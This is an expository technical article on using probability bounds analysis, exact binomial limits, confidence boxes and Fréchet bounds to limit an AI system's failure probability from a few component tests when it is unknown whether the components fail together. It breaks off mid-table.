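# Bounding an AI system's failure probability from few component tests when dependence is unknown

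## The quantity to be bounded and the data available

Probability bounds analysis is a group of methods for calculating with partly known probabilities. The analyst enters limits on the inputs, for instance that a part fails on 0 to 1 per cent of occasions, and gets limits on the quantity of interest. These are guaranteed to contain the true answer if the true inputs lie within the limits entered. George Boole put interval bounds on probabilities in 1854, and algorithms practical enough for routine risk assessment followed in the 1980s. Engineers have since applied these methods to power supplies and spacecraft, and environmental scientists have applied them to polluted soil.

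A company that deploys an AI system often combines several models with filters, tools and checking programs. It has some test results for each part, but it needs to know how often the whole system will fail.

Here, a component is a part of an AI system that someone can test and score as passing or failing on a case. A case is one occasion of use, such as one customer request or one piece of code to review. The failure probability of a component or a system is the chance that it fails on a case drawn from its actual use. This probability is meaningful only once it is clear exactly what is under test and what counts as failing. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed procedure for authorizing AI deployments, insists that decisions be about a configured system, meaning a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards. The same model with a different prompt may well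 have a different failure probability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a stricter scoring rule, one that flags borderline outputs, raises the measured rate of harm even when the model hasn't changed.

### Series and redundant systems

A series system fails if any one of its components fails. The standard example is a chain of AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps, often with tools). If one agent calculates a refund and passes the result to another, the job succeeds only if both do their part correctly. A redundant system fails only if all its components fail on the same case. Two checkers that read the same draft form a redundant system, because an error gets through only when both miss it. Arrangements such as a two-out-of-three vote lie in between.

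Whether a system is redundant or series depends on the kind of failure as well as on how the components are connected. Suppose either of two checkers can block a draft. The pair is redundant for missed errors but a series system for false alarms, since one mistaken objection is enough to block a good draft.

The failure probability of one component taken alone is its marginal. A joint failure is two or more components failing on the same case. If *a* and *b* are the marginals of two components and *j* is their joint failure probability, then

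- the redundant system fails with probability *j*;
- the series system fails with probability *a* + *b* − *j*.

The unknown *j* enters both lines, with opposite signs. A tendency to fail together therefore harms a redundant system and helps a series one.

Real counts make this concrete. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran two agents in a handoff on 6,000 retail and financial tasks and scored each agent with fixed code, so that no model sat in judgment. Both agents ran the same underlying model. The results fall into four cells:

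| | Downstream agent fails | Downstream agent passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream agent fails | 2,177 | 189 | 2,366 |
| Upstream agent passes | 52 | 3,582 | 3,634 |
| Total | 2,229 | 3,771 | 6,000 |

The totals give marginal failure rates of 39.4 per cent for the upstream agent and 37.2 per cent for the downstream one, and the top left cell gives a joint failure rate of 36.3 per cent. Multiplying the marginals, which is correct only if failures are independent, gives 14.6 per cent instead. Under independence, the top left cell would hold about 879 tasks and the other three would hold 1,487, 1,350 and 2,284, but the totals would be the same.

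So two tables can match on everything that separate component tests could reveal and still give different failure rates for the system. As a chain, these agents failed on 40.3 per cent of tasks, whereas independence would predict 61.9 per cent. Had the same counts come from two redundant agents, the pair would have failed about two and a half times as often as independence would predict. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that when failures tend to occur together, multiplying as if they were independent overestimates the risk for a chain and underestimates it for a redundant design. The second error is more serious because people add a second checker to make joint failure rare.

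### Randomness and ignorance

Risk analysts use the term aleatory uncertainty for the randomness of outcomes, which would prevent even someone who knew every failure probability exactly from predicting which case would fail next. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, here mostly of the failure rates. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) sets out the distinction for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) to regulate power plants.

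Testing can reduce ignorance about a failure rate, but not the randomness of individual failures. If a filter is known to fail on 1 case in 500, further testing will not make its next failure more predictable. It will help an analyst who cannot tell whether the rate is 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000. For advanced AI, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, judge that most of the uncertainty is ignorance. There is little historical data, outsiders often lack access to the models, and developers fit a model's internal structure to data, so they have no blueprint from which to derive its behavior.

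Probability bounds analysis represents randomness with a probability and ignorance with the width of an interval around that probability.

### Three things called dependence

The word "dependence" causes a good deal of trouble in this subject, because people use it for three separate matters.

Components may fail on the same cases in use. This is the dependence in the table above, and it determines *j*. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents with automatic checks, gives two reasons to expect it. First, checks at different stages share inputs, so a defect that gets past an early stage reaches a later one whose result is not independent of the earlier result. Second, checks from one catalogue share idioms and authors.

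Even for a single component, test cases that resemble one another provide less information than the same number of independent cases. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a language test set of 17,942 rows, all built from nine sentences. A model that has mastered one sentence is likely to pass on all its variants, so the set contains closer to nine observations than to eighteen thousand. The usual correction is to divide the sample size by the design effect, which is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ for groups of *m* cases with correlation ρ inside each group. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, each underlying rule produces about 45 questions on average, and the correlation averages 0.896. The design effect is then about 40, so the benchmark provides about as much information as 130 independent questions, and the margin of error rises from an apparent 1.2 percentage points to 7.5. The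 problem is probably common, since *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that a language-model evaluation often draws on only two to ten sources.

Dependence between test tasks doesn't imply dependence between component failures, or vice versa. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured design effects of only 1.00 to 1.16, so their 6,000 tasks were equivalent to more than 5,000 independent ones. Yet both agents failed on nine tenths of the tasks where either did. Conversely, a test set full of near-duplicates could be used on components that fail independently of each other.

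The analyst's uncertainties about two rates may also rise and fall together. Drouin and colleagues call this the state-of-knowledge correlation, and they illustrate it with two motor-operated valves in parallel, either of which is enough to keep the system working. The analyst has one body of data on valves of this type and uses it for both. Let *X* be the unknown failure probability, the same for each valve, and suppose that once *X* is given the valves fail independently. The chance that both fail is then *X*², and its expected value is not the square of the expected value of *X* but that square plus the variance:

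E(*X*²) = E(*X*)² + Var(*X*).

Squaring the mean of 1.5 in 1,000 gives 2.3 in a million, but the correct figure in the example is 6.0 in a million, about 2.7 times as high. The calculation assumes that the valves do not influence each other. The correct figure is higher because, if the analyst has underestimated how often one valve fails, the other also fails more often than expected. The same problem arises when an assessor takes the failure rates of two AI checkers from one benchmark result. The guidance warns against confusing this correlation with common-cause failure, in which one event disables several parts. It calls for including both in the model, since allowing for one does not allow for the other.

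### Why the data are thin

Tests are few partly because they are expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of about $800 in model-provider fees to run one agent through eight benchmarks, and up to $2,829 for a single benchmark with a leading model. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports more than $2,200 for one pass of one agent configuration over a set of software tasks, and a development cycle may need dozens of passes. Even an expensive evaluation may cover few distinct cases. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents working at a computer's command line, has 89 tasks with five attempts at each, and repeated attempts at the same task resemble one another.

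The failures that matter most are also rare. A component that fails once in 1,000 cases will get through 300 randomly drawn cases without a failure about three times in four. Kaur calculated that a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the public safety benchmark AdvBench, multiplies the odds of a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by 0.77, a small change. Her audit of eight test suites found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

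Nuclear engineers also deal with rare events, but they can pool years of records on similar pumps and valves. AI developers replace their models within months, and results from the old version do not automatically apply to the new one. Bhardwaj and colleagues restrict their reliability guarantees to the model versions, task mix and agent arrangement they tested. In Srivastava's scheme, a major model update by default invalidates any evidence that depends critically on the model.

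Testing the assembled system and counting its failures directly is better where people can run enough cases, and sometimes they do. But the parts often come from different firms. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, observe that customers who build on frontier models would benefit from a safety case for the model as a component (a structured argument, with evidence, that it is safe enough), and that developers do not currently supply one. The customer has to work from whatever results each supplier publishes. There can also be far more combinations to test than components. Ten candidate models for writing and ten for checking make twenty components but a hundred pairs. Even a team that owns all the parts may only test them separately. In *Bounded Loops*, each gate's error rate is measured individually,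 and the software compounds these rates on an assumption of independence that it labels but does not verify.

### The running example

For example, a system made up of components A and B must fail on at most 1 case in 1,000. Each component was tested on 300 cases and had no failures, but no case was used to test both. Each set of cases is a random sample from actual use, which is a generous assumption.

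No case in this record has a result for both components, so none can go into a two-by-two table. The tests do limit each component's own failure rate (300 cases without a failure support a rate below about 1 in 100, at 95 per cent confidence). They also limit the joint failure rate indirectly, because a joint failure requires A to fail. They provide no information about whether B tends to fail when A does.

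Suppose that each component fails on 1 case in 500. The failures might occur on exactly the same cases, independently of each other, or never on the same case. Under all three arrangements, the probability of 600 clean results on separate cases is 0.998 to the power 600, or about 30 per cent, so the record cannot be used to tell them apart. But if A and B are redundant checkers, the system fails on 2 cases in 1,000 under the first arrangement, which is twice the permitted rate, on 4 in a million under independence, and never under the third. For a chain, coinciding failures are the best case instead of the worst. If each component fails on 1 case in 1,500, the chain meets the requirement when the failures coincide and misses it when they occur on separate cases.

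More tests of the same kind would make the marginals more precise but would not narrow this gap. There are five main answers to it. Probability bounds analysis assumes nothing about how failures coincide and gives the full range of system failure probabilities that the marginals allow. A second approach is to run the components on the same cases, count the joint failures and use the counts to narrow that range. A third is to fit a copula, a function that joins marginal distributions into one joint distribution, and calculate the system's failure probability from that joint distribution. In conservative Bayesian methods, an assessor states a few beliefs that he or she can defend, and the analyst derives the worst conclusion consistent with them. Finally, some critics would not base a safety decision on such a computed number, whichever method produced it.

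They disagree largely about how often AI components fail together, since strong dependence makes it dangerous to multiply the components' failure probabilities and weak dependence makes the assumption-free range look needlessly wide. They also disagree about whether test results carry over to use, because an interval built on unrepresentative tests may exclude the true failure probability, and about whether a few hundred tests can give intervals narrow enough to distinguish a system that meets its requirement from one that does not.

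## What a few tests establish about one component

Component A in the running example passed all 300 of its test cases. It may never fail, or it may fail on 1 case in 1,000 or even 1 in 100, since components with those failure rates sometimes pass 300 cases in a row. A component that fails on 1 case in 10 is much less likely to do so. Statisticians use this difference to set an upper limit on the failure probability.

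### The limit after a clean run

Suppose that the component fails with probability *p* on each case and that the cases are independent. It passes one case with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* cases with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. As *p* rises, a clean run becomes less likely. The upper limit at confidence level *c* is the value of *p* at which the probability of a clean run has fallen to 1 − *c*. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 1 − *c* and solving for *p* gives

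*p* = 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*).

At 95 per cent confidence, 300 clean cases give 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.0099. A tester can also start from the rate to be ruled out and calculate how many clean cases that takes:

| Failure probability to stay below | Clean cases needed at 95% confidence | Clean cases needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
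| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If a component passes all *n* test cases, the upper limit on its failure probability at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, and Kaur traces its formal treatment to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A limit ten times lower requires ten times as many cases, while raising confidence from 95 to 99 per cent requires only about 50 per cent more.

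The running example requires a failure probability of at most 0.001, so the limit for A is about ten times too high. Solving the same formula for *c* shows that 300 clean cases give only 26 per cent confidence that the rate is 0.001 or less. In Srivastava's authorization scheme, the tester must fix the threshold before the test, and a claim whose upper limit exceeds the threshold counts as unresolved. This does not mean the claim is refuted, since A may well be good enough.

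Kaur's comparison of a failure rate with half that rate showed that a clean run reveals little about rare failures, but it reveals more about common ones. If the two rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, 458 clean prompts shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. With 520 prompts, a clean run is stronger evidence than a run with one failure as long as the higher rate is above about 1 in 750. When the higher rate is 1 in 10,000, the run with one failure carries about 26 times as much evidence as the clean run, measured in log-odds.

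### The exact interval when some cases fail

Clopper and Pearson extended this reasoning to any number of failures in 1934. Suppose *k* of *n* cases fail, and let α = 1 − *c*. The upper end of their interval is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would have probability α/2. The lower end is the value at which *k* or more failures would have probability α/2. If *k* is 0 the lower end is 0, and if *k* is *n* the upper end is 1. An analyst who only needs an upper limit can put the whole of α on that side, which gives the formula above when *k* is 0. For 300 cases the results are:

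| Failures | One-sided 95% upper limit | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0099 | 0 to 0.0122 |
| 1 | 0.0157 | 0.0001 to 0.0184 |
| 2 | 0.0208 | 0.0008 to 0.0239 |

One failure therefore raises the one-sided limit by more than half. A tester who wants to keep the limit below 0.01 while allowing for one failure needs 473 cases instead of 299, and has to choose that number before starting.

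Suppliers may report either one-sided or two-sided limits, so a customer who compares their figures should check which kind each supplier uses. Srivastava quotes a two-sided upper limit of 0.060 for 60 clean runs of an agent. The one-sided limit for the same runs is 0.049.

### Error bars in language-model evaluations

Evaluators of language models seldom report any such interval. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16 per cent reported any statistics. Evaluators who do report an interval usually use a normal approximation, which gives a 95 per cent interval of *r* ± 1.96 √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), where *r* is the observed failure rate. Component A had no failures in 300 cases, so its interval would be 0 ± 0, as if the tests had proved that it cannot fail.

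Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using this formula for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula's approximation in large samples. They simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the truth 92.5 per cent of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, also contained the truth too rarely. They fail completely after a clean run, because every resample of 300 passes consists of 300 passes. Arawjo gives the same warning about the bootstrap, based on simulations of evaluations with fewer than 100 items, and his software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items.

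Both papers recommend the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail data, a different approximation that does not shrink to zero width when there are no failures. Bowyer and colleagues consider the Clopper–Pearson interval wider than it needs to be. The Wilson interval is reasonable for reporting benchmark accuracy, but less so for setting a safety limit after a test with no failures. The one-sided Wilson limit for 0 failures in 300 cases is 0.0089. A component with a failure rate of 0.009 passes all 300 cases in nearly 7 per cent of tests, so at that rate the Wilson limit is too low more often than the nominal 5 per cent. The main simulation by Bowyer and colleagues would hardly show this, because it spread the true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and so included few models that fail this rarely. The Clopper–Pearson limit is too low at most 5 per cent of the time at every failure rate, and using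 it here raises the limit from 0.0089 to 0.0099.

### What 95 per cent confidence means

The 95 per cent confidence level means that if testers use this method many times, at least 95 per cent of the limits they calculate will be at or above the true failure probability. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that A's failure probability is below 0.0099, because A's failure probability is a fixed number and is either below that limit or not.

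Suppose a supplier tests 1,000 versions of a component on 300 cases each, and every version has a true failure rate of 2 per cent. About two versions will have no failures, and for both of these the limit of 0.0099 will be too low. The method's 95 per cent guarantee still holds, because more than 95 per cent of the 1,000 limits will be above 2 per cent. But the guarantee doesn't apply if a customer hears only about the tests without failures. To use the figure, the customer needs to know how many other tests the supplier ran and their results.

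The calculation also depends on how the supplier ran the test. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter on safety-critical software, lists the requirements for drawing conclusions from failure-free operation: the software must stay exactly the same throughout, the conditions must match those of future use, and the testers must detect every failure. For AI systems, whether the conditions match is a large question.

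A language model used as the scorer is unlikely to catch every failure. If it catches only a fraction *s* of failures, 300 passes in a row limit the rate of detected failures to 0.0099 and the rate of actual failures to 0.0099/*s*. If it misses half of them, the limit on actual failures is 0.020. Arawjo found that with pass-or-fail scores, closer agreement with human raters reduces the risk of a false finding when evaluators compare systems, but doesn't remove it. He recommends having people label a random sample of the cases and using their labels to correct the model's scores.

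### Confidence boxes

A limit at a single confidence level discards some of what the test established. The 300 clean cases support limits of 0.0023 at 50 per cent confidence, 0.0076 at 90 per cent and 0.0152 at 99 per cent, and an analyst who has to combine A with other components may want all of these. For some problems, a single curve called a confidence distribution gives the limits for every level, but no such curve exists for a failure probability estimated from counts.

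Balch (2012) introduced a two-curve generalization in *Mathematical foundations for a theory of confidence structures*. Ferson, Balch and colleagues (2013) named it the confidence box, or c-box, and published code for it in *Computing with Confidence*. A c-box has the form of a probability box (p-box), a pair of cumulative distribution functions between which the true one is known to lie. To be a c-box, it must be built from data so that analysts can read confidence intervals at every level from it.

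For *k* failures in *n* cases, the two edges are the cumulative distribution functions of two beta distributions, a standard family on the range from 0 to 1:

- the left edge is Beta(*k*, *n* − *k* + 1);
- the right edge is Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k*).

Both edges come from the binomial probabilities behind the Clopper–Pearson interval. The height of the left edge at *p* is the probability of *k* or more failures in *n* cases when the failure probability is *p*. The height of the right edge is the probability of *k* + 1 or more, so the vertical gap between the edges is the probability of exactly *k* failures. The gap exists because the number of failures must be whole, and it matters most in small samples.

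To get an interval, the analyst picks two heights and finds where the left edge reaches the lower height and the right edge reaches the upper one. The result is always the Clopper–Pearson interval, and its confidence level is the difference between the heights. Ferson and colleagues give the example of 2 events in 10 trials, for which heights of 0.05 and 0.95 produce a 90 per cent interval from 0.037 to 0.507.

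For component A, *k* is 0 and *n* is 300. On a graph with failure probability along the bottom and confidence up the side, the c-box is the region between a vertical line at zero and the curve 1 − (1 − *p*)^300. The left edge is at zero because a clean run provides no evidence that A ever fails. The curve on the right climbs steeply from the bottom left corner, to 0.26 at a failure probability of 0.001 and 0.78 at 0.005. At 0.0099, the limit from the formula, it reaches 0.95, and then it flattens out towards 1. With no data, the c-box would fill the whole square from 0 to 1 in both directions, which is a vacuous bound.

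To check the coverage of a c-box by simulation, an experimenter fixes a true failure probability, generates many sets of test results and records the heights of the two edges at the true value for each set. The heights of a perfectly calibrated single curve would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Singhing with Confidence* (2021) reports that the distributions of heights for the binomial c-box's two edges lie on either side of this even spread and never cross it, so the intervals are sometimes wider than necessary but never too narrow. Software for uncertainty calculations, such as the tool described in *The Creation of Puffin, the Automatic Uncertainty Compiler* (2021), now includes the same pair of beta distributions.

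C-boxes are more useful than ordinary confidence intervals in later calculations. Balch proved that a result calculated from c-boxes still has the confidence property if the c-boxes come from independent data, whereas two separate 95 per cent limits lose some of their confidence when combined.

### Comparison with a Bayesian posterior

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes beliefs about the failure probability before the test, and updates it with the results to get a posterior distribution. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With this prior, the posterior after *k* failures in *n* cases is Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1).

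With a uniform prior, the posterior for component A's failure probability is Beta(1, 301). Its 95 per cent point is 0.0099, the same as the c-box limit to four decimal places. The prior in effect adds one more failure-free case. The posterior also specifies how likely the values below that limit are, which the c-box does not. The posterior probability that A meets the 0.001 requirement is 26 per cent, but the c-box only bounds it between 26 and 100 per cent. The posterior probability that A fails on its next case is 1 in 302, whereas the c-box gives a range from 0 to 1 in 301.

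The Bayesian's extra precision comes from the prior. A uniform prior gives A a 99.9 per cent chance of missing its requirement before any test, even though it looks neutral. Statisticians have proposed other priors for cases of ignorance, and these give different answers. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1, lowers the 95 per cent limit for A to about 0.0064. In another paper titled *Computing with Confidence*, Ferson, O'Rawe and Balch compared five such priors on a small data set in which the event of interest never occurred. Four of the five posteriors lay inside the c-box, and all five together differed by more than the width of the box.

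Someone with good reasons for a particular prior will learn more from the posterior than from the c-box, and some methods need only a few stated beliefs rather than a full prior. For someone without such reasons, the c-box is the safer starting point because its coverage doesn't depend on a choice of prior that can't be checked against the data.

### What similar test cases cost

All of these limits assume independent cases. Suppose instead that A's 300 cases consist of 30 templates with 10 variants each, such as one customer complaint with ten different names and amounts. If the correlation within a template is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. The 300 cases then provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.0099 to 0.053. Other correlations give:

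| Correlation within a template | Design effect | Effective number of cases | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 0.010 |
| 0.037 | 1.33 | 225 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 0.053 |
| 0.74 | 7.66 | 39 | 0.074 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 0.095 |

The values 0.037 and 0.74 come from real evaluations in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. The lower value is typical of software tasks from the same code repository, and the higher one is for variants of the same school mathematics question. The paper also found that, with 100 mathematics problems from 10 templates, 95 per cent intervals that ignored the correlation and assumed independence contained the true score about half the time.

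Running the same prompt several times creates the same problem. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), researchers ran each prompt three times on each model and found failures in 14.4 per cent of runs. If those failures had been independent, about 63 per cent of the prompt–model pairs would have had no failures in three runs. The actual figure was 82 per cent, because the failures were concentrated in a few prompts.

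The correlation is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between templates, so it cannot be estimated from a run in which every case passes, because the results do not vary. Clustered standard errors, the usual correction, are zero for such a run. The clustered Bayesian model that Bowyer and colleagues recommend does produce an answer, but the amount of clustering in it then comes largely from the prior.

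A tester can borrow the correlation from an earlier version of the component or from a similar system that did fail sometimes. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, intervals widened using a correlation taken from separate questions contained the true score 93 per cent of the time, even with only 10 templates. But the correlation on the software tasks ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across most of the agents tested, and the paper gives no evidence that a value measured on one model holds for another. It is also unclear whether rare failures cluster the way ordinary mistakes do.

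If the templates are a random sample, we can calculate an upper limit on the failure probability *p* without knowing how correlated a template's variants are. A template's ten variants can all pass only if the first one does, which has probability 1 − *p*. The probability that all 30 templates pass on every variant is therefore at most (1 − *p*)^30, which gives a 95% upper limit of 0.095 on *p*, the same as if each template were counted as a single test.

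The choice of what to count as one test can greatly change the upper limit on a failure rate. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, reports no false alarms in 20 physical units, which gives an upper limit of 0.139 on the false-alarm rate. Dividing the same data more finely gives no false alarms in 54 units and a limit of 0.054. The protocol bases its safety decision on the 20 physical units and treats the finer count as descriptive. This is correct unless someone can show that the subdivisions behave independently.

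A tester who has not yet written the cases can avoid most of this loss by writing more templates rather than more variants of each. Three hundred templates with one variant each would bring the limit for A back to 0.0099. At a correlation of 0.74, going from 5 to 10 variants per template reduces the standard deviation of the score by only about 2 per cent.

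## Bounding combined failures without assuming independence

An analyst who has tested components only on separate cases can assume that they fail independently and multiply their marginal failure probabilities. Alternatively, the analyst can find the smallest and largest values of the joint failure probability *j* that the marginals allow, and carry both through the calculation.

### The case for assuming nothing

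If two redundant checkers each fail on 1 case in 1,000 and always fail on the same cases, the independence product of 1 in a million is too low by a factor of 1,000. The largest possible factor is 1 divided by the larger of the two failure probabilities, so the product can be further off when both components are reliable. In the handoff experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, joint failures were 2.48 times as common as they would be under independence, and the maximum possible was 2.54 times.

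With rare failures, even weak dependence matters. If *r* is the correlation between the failures of two components, then

*j* = *ab* + *r* √(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

For the two checkers, a correlation of 0.1 makes *j* about 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times what independence would give. The second checker still catches nine tenths of the errors the first misses, and a team might well be pleased with that rate.

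Ferson and Siegrist write in *Verified computation with probabilities* that analysts often assume independence without any evidence for it. Their example is a set of backup generators standing side by side, which one flood can disable together, as happened in New Orleans and Fukushima. Failure records seldom show whether failures are independent. Jacob, Dubois and colleagues observe in *Estimating Probability of Failure of a Complex System Based on Partial Information* that aircraft parts fail rarely and two parts fail together even more rarely, so engineers cannot estimate the correlation from experience.

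An interval that covers every possible dependence avoids this error, because it contains the true system failure probability whenever the marginals are right. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) conclude that the default "should be no assumption rather than an independence assumption". Analysts who can justify independence on empirical or theoretical grounds should still use it, because it gives a narrower answer.

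The mathematics is much older than this advice. Boole found limits on the probability that two events both occur, and in 1935 Maurice Fréchet proved that nobody can tighten such limits without information about dependence. Analysts therefore call them Fréchet bounds. Theodore Hailperin showed in 1965 how to find the corresponding limits for any logical combination of events, and Ferson and his co-authors applied them to engineering risk assessments.

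In November 2026 Srivastava proposed the same default for AI. Under R-BED, an evaluator who relies on two controls uses the Fréchet bounds unless someone has demonstrated that the controls fail independently. If one control fails 10 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, both fail together between 0 and 10 per cent of the time. Evidence for independence includes separate code, data, vendors and causes of failure, but the evaluator still treats the controls as possibly correlated unless a test with both degraded shows otherwise.

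This standard is hard to meet. Using separate vendors makes some shared causes of failure less likely, but two vendors may have trained their models on much the same text. Counting joint failures is no easier. A tester would need to run both checkers on about three million cases without a joint failure to show that they fail together on at most 1 case in a million. In practice, the rule would therefore leave most evaluators of rare failures with the Fréchet bounds. Nobody has yet tested whether R-BED leads to better decisions.

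### Deriving the bounds

Two components with marginals *a* and *b* can both fail only on a case where the first fails, so *j* cannot exceed *a*. For the same reason it cannot exceed *b*. The failure probability of a series system, *a* + *b* − *j*, cannot exceed 1, so *j* must be at least *a* + *b* − 1. It must also be at least 0. Putting these limits on *j* into *a* + *b* − *j* gives the limits for a series system:

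- both fail: max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ *j* ≤ min(*a*, *b*);
- at least one fails: max(*a*, *b*) ≤ *a* + *b* − *j* ≤ min(1, *a* + *b*).

The lower bound on the probability that two components both fail is zero unless their individual failure probabilities add up to more than 1, as they can in adversarial testing. If one filter misses 70 per cent of a set of attacks and another misses 60 per cent, at least 30 per cent of the attacks get past both.

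For *m* components with marginals *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, the analyst can combine the first two, treat the result as one component, combine it with the third, and so on. The results are:

- all fail: at least max(0, *a*₁ + … + *a*ₘ − (*m* − 1)) and at most the smallest marginal;
- at least one fails: at least the largest marginal and at most min(1, *a*₁ + … + *a*ₘ).

A simple construction shows that these bounds are sharp. For each case, a pointer stops at a uniformly random point on the rim of a wheel, which has length 1. We assign each component an arc of the rim as long as its failure probability, and the component fails when the pointer stops on its arc. We can place the arcs anywhere without changing the components' individual failure probabilities.

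If all the arcs start at the same point, the shorter ones lie within the longest. All the components then fail together with a probability equal to the smallest marginal, and at least one fails with a probability equal to the largest. If each arc instead starts where the previous one ends, the arcs overlap only after going all the way round. Together they then cover as much of the rim as possible, which is the sum of their lengths or the whole rim, whichever is smaller. The stretch that lies under every arc is as short as possible, with length max(0, *a*₁ + … + *a*ₘ − (*m* − 1)).

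These two layouts reach all four limits. Using the first layout for some fraction of cases and the second for the rest can give any value in between without changing the marginals. Narrowing the interval therefore requires information beyond the marginals.

### Boole's problem for a whole system

Many systems are neither purely series nor purely redundant. Engineers describe them with a fault tree, a diagram that shows how component failures combine through "and" and "or" gates to cause system failure. Boole's problem is to find the limits on the probability of such a compound event when only some of the probabilities involved are known.

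Hailperin turned it into a linear program, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a sum subject to conditions that are also sums. With *n* components there are 2ⁿ failure patterns, since each component either fails or passes on a given case. Let *x*(*T*) be the probability that exactly the components in the set *T* fail. Then:

- every *x*(*T*) is at least 0, and together they add up to 1;
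- for each component, the *x*(*T*) of all patterns in which it fails add up to its marginal;
- the system's failure probability is the sum of *x*(*T*) over the patterns that bring the system down.

Minimizing and maximizing the last sum gives the lower and upper ends of the interval. Each solution is a joint distribution with the required marginals, so the interval is sharp. If the analyst knows only a range for a marginal, the second condition becomes a pair of inequalities and the method still works.

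A two-out-of-three vote among components A, B and C fails when at least two of them fail. If each component fails on 2 cases in 1,000 and the failures are independent, the vote fails on about 12 cases in a million. If the dependence is unknown, the vote could fail on as many as 3 cases in 1,000, making it less reliable than any single component. This worst case occurs when only A and B fail on 1 case in 1,000, only A and C on another, and only B and C on a third. The rate can't be higher because the components have a total of 6 failures per 1,000 cases, and each failure of the vote requires at least two.

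A quicker method applies the Fréchet bounds at each gate of the tree in turn, but it gives too high a limit for the vote. The system fails if A and B fail, or A and C, or B and C. Each pair can fail together on at most 0.002 of cases, and adding the three pairs gives 0.006, twice the correct figure. The sum is too high because each component appears in two pairs, so the three pairs can't all reach 0.002 on separate cases. If A's failures coincide with all of B's and all of C's, for example, then all three components fail on the same cases, and the system fails on 0.002 of all cases.

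Jacob and colleagues give a simple example of the problem. The event "A fails or A does not fail" is certain, but if A fails with probability 0.3, the rule for an "or" gate gives an interval from 0.7 to 1. Intervals computed this way always contain the true probability but can be wider than necessary. They describe a compromise that also keeps limits on every pair of intermediate results and solves a small linear program with eight unknowns at each step. This gives exactly 1 for the certain event, and the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of steps. Keeping limits on triples is even more accurate but takes longer.

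The full linear program is exact, but it doubles in size with every added component. Ten components have 1,024 failure patterns, and 30 have about a billion. A cleverer method is unlikely to remove this obstacle in general, because the problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* (Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra, 2026) proves that even finding the tightest bounds on the probability that at least one event occurs is NP-hard when the input includes joint probabilities for some pairs of events. With marginals alone, those bounds have the simple form derived above.

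Ferson and colleagues point out that the exact calculation for a fault tree with repeated events is also NP-hard under independence. Neither hardness result matters much for an AI system with perhaps ten parts, because standard software easily solves a linear program with 1,024 unknowns.

The gate-by-gate method is exact when no component appears twice. Ferson and colleagues applied it to a textbook example in which a pump fills a pressure tank. The tank ruptures if it is defective, if a certain relay fails, or if the pressure switch fails together with at least one of three other parts. If failures are independent, the risk is 3.5 in 100,000 per use. Without any assumption about dependence, it could be anywhere from 3 to 14 in 100,000, so the conventional figure is near the low end.

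Nearly all of this width comes from the single "and" gate, where the pressure switch and another part must fail together. When Ferson and colleagues specified a weak correlation at that gate, but still assumed nothing about how the relay's failures related to those of the parts below it, the interval shrank to 3.499 to 3.504 in 100,000.

### Series and redundant pairs compared

The running example shows the same asymmetry. To be 95 per cent confident of two limits at once, an analyst can take a 97.5 per cent limit for each, because the two 2.5 per cent chances of error add up to at most 5 per cent. This is the Bonferroni rule. For 300 clean cases, the 97.5 per cent limit is 0.0122, which gives these upper limits for the pair:

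| | No assumption about dependence | Independence |
|---|---|---|
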